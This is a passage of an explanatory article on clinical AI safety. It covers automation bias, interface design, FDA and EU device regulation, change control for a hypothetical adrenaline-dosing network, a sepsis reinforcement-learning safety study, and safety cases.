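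Developers also have an incentive to add an approval step even if it catches few errors, because Douthwaite's method sets fewer objectives for a network that only advises. Experiments can measure how much protection the step gives. A clinician who catches 83% of errors cuts the number that reach patients to about a sixth. Clinicians who did only as well as the most experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions would catch fewer than half. The clinician and the network may also fail on the same patients, since complex cases are hard for both.

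For the antibiotic adviser, it is reasonable to hold the prescribing doctor responsible, because the doctor has time, other information and a real choice. For adrenaline, a confirmation button mainly shifts the blame to the nurse unless the hospital has shown that its nurses catch wrong recommendations in the time available. If the hospital has not shown this, the people who designed the system and chose to install it should bear most of the responsibility for a wrong dose.

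### Designing for disagreement

A screen that shows only "anaphylaxis 17%, give adrenaline" gives a nurse little to check. In the invented network, that figure could come from a patient with a rash and no other recorded findings, while the patient with all three findings recorded has 21%. The screen should show each value with its age and source, and which values are missing. It should also list relevant factors the network cannot take into account, such as sepsis or an earlier dose of adrenaline.

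The software can prompt clinicians for their view before it shows its recommendation, as the Utrecht pneumonia system did. Everett and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's opinion first and found no significant difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. The advice in that trial was usually good, so the trial provides little evidence about protection against bad advice. The London doctors chose their own doses first and caught most of the unsafe recommendations, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

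The software also has to keep its assessment separate from the doctor's. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the doctor's answers influenced the model's supposedly independent assessment, although the model was instructed to assess the case first. A Bayesian network avoids this if the program never enters the doctor's opinion as evidence.

In an emergency, there is no time for a full assessment. The device could instead ask a nurse whether the patient has a new rash or swelling and whether anyone has just given a new drug. A nurse can answer both questions at a glance, and the answers would add information that ALARM lacks. If nobody responds, the fallback has to take over.

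When clinicians override a recommendation, the software should record their reason from a short list of options such as "reading is wrong", "already treated" or "disagree with diagnosis". Someone then has to compare each reason with what happened to the patient. A sample of accepted recommendations needs the same review, because the override records don't include errors that clinicians missed.

Training should include cases in which the system fails. The review of sepsis care suggests running simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations and having clinicians pause whenever the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. For the AMTS, staff could practise on simulated cases in which it treats a septic patient for anaphylaxis, or gives morphine because adrenaline has raised the patient's heart rate. They should also practise recognising anaphylaxis when the AMTS recommends nothing.

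These exercises can measure how many errors staff catch, but a few exercises give only a rough estimate. If nurses catch 17 of 20 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their true rate runs from 64% to 95%. The exercises also need to run during normal shifts, when the nurse has other patients and does not know that the next recommendation is a test.

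## What does the law require, and what must a safety case argue?

The same Bayesian network may need no regulatory approval or the strictest kind, depending on how its output is used. For example, a company could build three products on one inference program. An antibiotic adviser suggests drugs to a doctor who has hours to decide. An emergency adviser tells a nurse to give adrenaline now. An infusion device, like the hypothetical AMTS, gives the adrenaline itself.

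| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic adviser | May escape the device rules | Medical device, probably in one of the two highest risk classes |
| Emergency adviser | Medical device | Medical device, highest class |
| Infusion device | Medical device, with extra guidance on closed-loop control | Medical device, highest class |

In England, all three would also need safety cases, one from the company and one from each hospital that uses the product.

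### Antibiotic advice in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
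- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January.

In one of its examples, which closely resembles the antibiotic adviser, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the 2022 version, under which software had to offer more than one recommendation.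 Cooley also says that such software can now count as exempt, but the FDA's wording is weaker because the agency could later decide to enforce the rules.

An influence diagram always has a highest-scoring treatment, but that treatment may not be the only appropriate one. In the earlier example, the narrow antibiotic scored 84 and the broad one 81, so a doctor could reasonably choose either. The developer would be in a stronger legal position showing both in order, since the FDA explicitly accepts ranked lists.

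The exemption also depends on the kind of readings the software uses. A single blood pressure result counts as medical information, but the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. An adviser could lose the exemption when a hospital connects it to the monitors, even though its network and probability tables stay the same.

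To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and which patients supplied the data. The software should also show the doctor when an input is missing. In one FDA example, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases but fails this condition because doctors cannot see which variables influenced a recommendation or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

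A Bayesian network can do better here, because its developer can publish every probability table and the software can list the findings behind each posterior probability. Few developers have published theirs, though, and a doctor has no time to read several hundred probabilities. A short account of where the important numbers came from would be more useful.

Urgency could still rule out the exemption. The FDA does not apply it to time-critical decisions, and a patient on a ventilator who goes into septic shock needs antibiotics quickly. The developer might therefore have to limit the adviser to stable patients. The FDA sets no general time limit, but in one example it excludes software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

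### Advice in an emergency

The emergency adviser is a medical device under the FDA's reading of the law. The closest example is software that checks for poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends an antidote. It uses only symptoms, an earlier diagnosis and a blood level from the patient's record, not monitor signals, but the FDA still classes it as a device because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason.

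The FDA is concerned that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has little time. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA cites only one article in support, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. The experiments in the previous section are better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. But most of those clinicians were not under severe time pressure, so the experiments do not show how much urgency worsens the problem.

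Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance added conditions that were arguably not in the statute. The statute does not mention urgency, but it does require that a professional can review the basis for the advice. A nurse with one minute to give adrenaline cannot do that, so the FDA's reading is easier to defend in that case than for a decision that can wait most of a day.

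### A device that gives the drug

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) applies at least in part to the infusion device. It covers devices that automatically adjust a drug or another treatment in response to a measurement, including systems that control blood pressure with drugs. The AMTS only partly fits this description, because it starts a drug when a diagnosis becomes probable enough, and no sensor measures anaphylaxis. The FDA invites developers to ask in advance when they are unsure how it will regulate a device.

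The FDA wants the developer to analyse three sources of hazards:

- **Patients.** They respond differently to the same dose, and other drugs can change the response. A network without a variable for noradrenaline that a nurse has already given would need a good justification.
- **The device.** Sensors drift, parts lose contact with one another, and a supplier may change a component or the drug's formulation.
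- **Users.** They may trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to do the task themselves.

The developer should also identify where the device's method differs from current care. For the AMTS, the developer would have to include ALARM's lack of variables for rash and the other signs doctors use to recognise anaphylaxis.

The FDA says this guidance makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, and it asks developers to discuss learned control algorithms with the agency individually. A developer therefore cannot look up how many patients' data should support each row of a probability table. The type of application required depends on the device's risk class. Sedasys, which left the choice of drug and patient to a clinician, needed premarket approval, the most demanding route.

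In the United States, mainly the states decide who may prescribe the drug, so device approval does not settle that question. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot excludes injectable drugs. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product.

A hospital might avoid the question by having a doctor write an order in advance, as doctors already do for pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief. For the AMTS, the order would be to give adrenaline when the probability of anaphylaxis exceeds 2%. The doctor who signed it would take responsibility for a threshold and a network they might be unable to judge.

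### Stricter classes in Europe, two safety cases in England

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Advice on antibiotics for ventilated patients would probably be in one of the upper two classes, so a product that is exempt from regulation in the United States could be subject to some of the strictest rules in Europe. The European Commission proposed relaxing Rule 11 in December 2025.

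Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it makes a diagnosis that largely determines how it treats the patient. Closed-loop systems are an example given in the rule, and the AMTS fits the rule well. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in class IIa and above before a company can sell them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in products that need such an assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028. A Bayesian network probably counts as AI under the Act's broad definition, even if experts supplied its probabilities.

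The Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. If developers do not train a system on data, these rules apply only to their test data. The training-data rules would therefore cover 1,000 records used to estimate how many patients have anaphylaxis, but not an expert's guess that 1% do. The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which conflicts with Douthwaite's plan to run the AMTS without supervision.

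In England, two NHS standards apply alongside the law on medical devices. DCB0129 covers companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers organisations that use it. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinician who takes responsibility for them. This division suits a network like ALARM because the company can show that the software calculates correctly, but the hospital decides which blood pressures count as "low" and which syringes it stocks.

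### What the device standards leave open

Regulators expect developers to follow international standards, and three matter most here.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the developer to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk, and keep checking it after the product is on sale. The standard leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

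IEC 62304 covers the development of medical software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could kill someone is in class C. The developer has to document requirements, test the code and track every version.

IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop control and requires the developer to describe how the patient responds to treatment, how the controller handles disturbances, and what the device does when it detects a fault.

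None of the three gives a method for checking a probability table. A company could store the apparently misordered heart-rate table from Douthwaite's copy of ALARM under version control, confirm that the software loads it correctly and test all the code that uses it, and the mistake would remain. ISO 14971 would require the company to deal with the hazard if someone identified it, but it does not require anyone to compare each row with medical knowledge.

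The standards also do not specify how many records a row needs, or how to find out whether earlier treatment has biased them. Douthwaite's objectives for structure, probabilities and behaviour partly fill this gap, and a developer could include them in the ISO 14971 process.

### Changing the network after approval

A hospital's network may need new probabilities when its patients or treatments change, but an approval covers the version the regulator reviewed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a company can get some changes approved in advance. The company can then make the changes in its plan without a new application for each one, although other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

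A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The guidance originally concerned machine learning, but *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA widened its scope to AI in general. This may help developers whose experts revise a network's tables by hand. If the FDA did not count such a network as AI, a separate draft from August 2024 might apply, which King & Spalding say would allow similar plans for devices without AI.

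A plan that limits only the size of each change could be dangerous. Suppose the AMTS has a 2% threshold for adrenaline, and the plan lets a hospital set the prior probability of anaphylaxis anywhere between 0.5% and 2%. The hospital finds that 0.6% of its patients have anaphylaxis and lowers the prior from 1% to this figure. With low vascular resistance, the posterior is now

(0.006 × 0.98) / (0.006 × 0.98 + 0.994 × 0.30) ≈ 1.9%

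The AMTS will never give adrenaline again. The new number is more accurate than the old one, and withholding the drug is correct by the threshold formula. But a change of less than half a percentage point has disabled one of the device's main functions, and staff who rely on it may not know.

The plan should therefore limit changes in recommendations as well as in numbers. Before each update, the company could use the comparison from the section on proofs to list every combination of readings for which the old and new networks give different recommendations. Clinicians would review the list, and the update would go ahead only if the differences fell within the limits agreed with the FDA. The company also has to state in the plan where new data come from, and exclude from those data any diagnoses that rest only on the AMTS's own output.

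### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports a safety analysis of the AI Clinician, an algorithm that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, not a Bayesian network. In reinforcement learning, a program is trained to find the decisions that earn the most points. This one was trained on past patients' records, gaining points when a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and losing points when a patient died.

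The researchers followed a method called AMLAS, which starts from hazards to patients and derives safety requirements for the learned part of a system. With clinical experts, they defined four decisions that would usually be dangerous, covering too much and too little of each treatment. They then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in 984,269 data points from American intensive-care records:

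| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times patients were in this condition | Unsafe decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less, with low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
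| Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the third, which was rare, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it, subtracting 30 points for every unsafe decision. They chose this number by trial and error.

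| | Unsafe decisions | Reduction compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 7% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% |

The doctors' figures in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the second. Some decisions may count in two rows, or one figure may be a misprint. With the higher total, the reductions would be 11% and 16%.

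Retraining only slightly lowered the researchers' estimate of the value of the AI Clinician's decisions, from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the doctors. Some of the fall reflects the new penalties. But these values are estimates from the records of patients whom doctors treated. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients would have done better, and they say that the system was a proof of concept, not meant for real use as it stood.

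Some of the doctors' decisions were not mistakes. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some patients near the end of life may have remained in the data. Doctors were also more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. The AI Clinician was 12% safer than the doctors by this count, but this is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe.

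The 18,929 remaining unsafe recommendations also show that a penalty can't guarantee safety. As with the patient allergic to an antibiotic, a program can still make an unsafe recommendation whenever the expected gain elsewhere exceeds the penalty. A separate rule could block the maximum vasopressor dose for every patient with a blood pressure above 95. Too little treatment is harder to prevent because there is no dose to block. For a patient with very low blood pressure and no treatment, the rule would have to call a doctor.

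The same method would work for a Bayesian network. If the network is small, the developer could check each unsafe situation against every combination of readings, not only those in old records. The list of situations would still depend on experts. Festor and colleagues mention several that they left out, such as giving fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure.

### A network as safety evidence

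A Bayesian network can also help make existing care safer without recommending anything. In *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used one to study why patients miss their heart medication after surgery.

Chest surgery can set off atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Patients who already take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, should continue them after surgery. But a patient cannot swallow tablets after an operation to remove the food pipe, and some common beta-blockers cannot be given intravenously.

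The researchers first drew a flowchart of how doctors, pharmacists and nurses handle the drug. They then applied a fixed set of prompts to it, such as "omission" and "incorrect", to find what could go wrong. This produced five hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, too little and too much. Possible causes of the first hazard, no drug, included low blood pressure, an unsuitable form of the drug, too few staff and a broken pump.

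They then learned a network with six variables from the records of 7,202 hospital stays, to compare what experts expected with what had happened. For chest surgery patients who had taken beta-blockers before, it gave these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation without a beta-blocker after surgery | 60% |
| Atrial fibrillation with a beta-blocker after surgery | 49% |
| Received a beta-blocker when blood pressure was normal | 45% |
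| Received a beta-blocker when blood pressure was low | 24% |

The last two rows are useful safety evidence. They support the experts' view that low blood pressure is a common reason for a missed dose, and the hospital can look for a way to deal with it.

The first two rows are less reliable. Jia and colleagues warn that the network's arrows do not show causes, but they describe the 11-point difference as a benefit of the drug and calculate that treating nine patients prevents one case. Patients with low blood pressure were less likely to get the drug and may have been sicker, which could explain part of the difference. The study's diagnosis codes cover heart-rhythm disorders in general, and some patients may have had atrial fibrillation before surgery.

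The network was also poor at predicting who would develop atrial fibrillation. It was right for 72% of test patients but identified only 6% of those who had the condition. From the published figures, about 28% of the test patients had it, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been just as accurate. The learned arrows also depended heavily on a technical setting that has no accepted value.

One unexpected result shows how easy such a network is to misread. Epidural pain relief can lower blood pressure, but the network had no arrow between the two. It did connect epidurals directly with missed beta-blockers, which suggested that nurses withheld the drug whenever they saw an epidural. The researchers tested this by reconstructing the order of events for 141 patients with epidurals. Low blood pressure came directly after the epidural in 88 cases, and the network probably missed this link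 because it used only one blood pressure reading per patient. None of the 141 had both undergone chest surgery and taken beta-blockers before, so most had no need for the drug.

Jia and colleagues then omitted epidurals from the causes of missed doses in their safety argument. The data do not justify this, because the data contain no patients with an epidural who should have continued their beta-blockers. Epidurals could still be a common cause of missed doses in those patients.

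### How a safety case fits together

Jia and colleagues set out their safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, with notes on the setting in which it should hold. Smaller claims below it divide the problem into parts, and each branch should end in evidence. Their main claim was that the hospital controls the risk of atrial fibrillation. They divided this claim into prescribing, dispensing and giving the drug, then into hazards and causes.

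For a broken pump, they suggested measuring how often staff replace it in time after an alarm. The records they used had no data on this or on staffing, so two of the four claims at the bottom of the branch they developed had no safety evidence yet. A diagram that shows which claims lack evidence makes such gaps easy to find.

A safety case for the AMTS could start from this claim: in adults in one named intensive care unit, the AMTS causes no more deaths or serious injuries than the same unit would have without it. The setting would specify the monitors, the drug concentrations and how quickly staff can reach a patient. Six smaller claims have to hold:

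| Part | Claim | Safety evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The probabilities describe this unit's patients | Number of patients behind each table row, diagnoses confirmed independently | Earlier treatment may have biased the records |
| Network (weakest link) | It separates patients who need each drug from those who do not | Confirmed cases, silent running, checks of all combinations | ALARM cannot tell anaphylaxis from sepsis |
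| Software | It calculates the posteriors correctly | Comparison with a separately written program | Both programs load the same tables |
| Dose limits | No single fault can cause a dangerous dose | Fault analysis, tests of the pump's own limits | Someone may load the wrong syringe |
| People | Staff respond in time and notice missed treatment | Exercises during normal shifts | Staff may watch patients less closely |
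| Monitoring | The hospital notices harm early and stops the device | Written rules for stopping, regular review of deaths | Anaphylaxis is too rare for quick detection |

The network is the weakest part because ALARM cannot distinguish anaphylaxis from sepsis, and testing cannot change that. Strong safety evidence for the other parts does not compensate for this. An accurate pump would still deliver an unnecessary dose, and a dose limit does not help a patient who needs adrenaline and gets none.

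The developer could claim less by limiting the system to calling staff to the bedside. This version would need much weaker safety evidence, but it would call staff to almost a third of patients. The developer could also build a new network that includes rashes, recent drugs and sepsis, and start the safety case again.

Small doubts add up, even when no single claim is obviously weak. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the six claims and the doubts are independent, the developer can be only about 74% confident (0.95⁶) that all six hold. If the doubts are related, that figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. A reader who sees six well-supported claims may easily overestimate how well they support the conclusion.

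### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Someone who has to argue that a product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The company that pays for the work also wants to sell the product, which makes this bias worse. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has criticised safety cases for this bias and argues that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

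In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger of a fuel fire. Jia and colleagues call this general problem "paper safety", meaning that good documents take the place of real safety.

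Their reply is to compare the argument continually with data from the hospital. In their own study, this worked for their idea about nurses and epidurals, which the reconstruction of events disproved. It failed when the network linked missed beta-blockers to more atrial fibrillation, as the experts had predicted. They said that this confirmed the analysis without ruling out that the untreated patients had been sicker, so the data gave little protection against a conclusion that everyone already expected.

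Developers can make the bias less harmful by deciding before each test which result would disprove the claim. For the AMTS, they could agree to withdraw the claim that it misses fewer than 1% of anaphylaxis cases if it misses any of the first 299. They should also record failed tests and abandoned networks, since a safety case that contains only successes is misleading.

A hospital or regulator can also pay an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the safety case. A reviewer asked to confirm that the AMTS's failure analysis is complete may check every row of the table and find nothing wrong. If asked instead to find a patient whom the AMTS would harm, an intensive-care doctor would probably think of sepsis within minutes.

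Leveson's approach still needs a way to decide when the search for failures has gone on long enough. A regulator has to approve or reject the device, and a hospital has to decide whether to use it. A written argument lets them see which assumptions their decisions depend on, provided that someone with no stake in the product has tried to disprove those assumptions.
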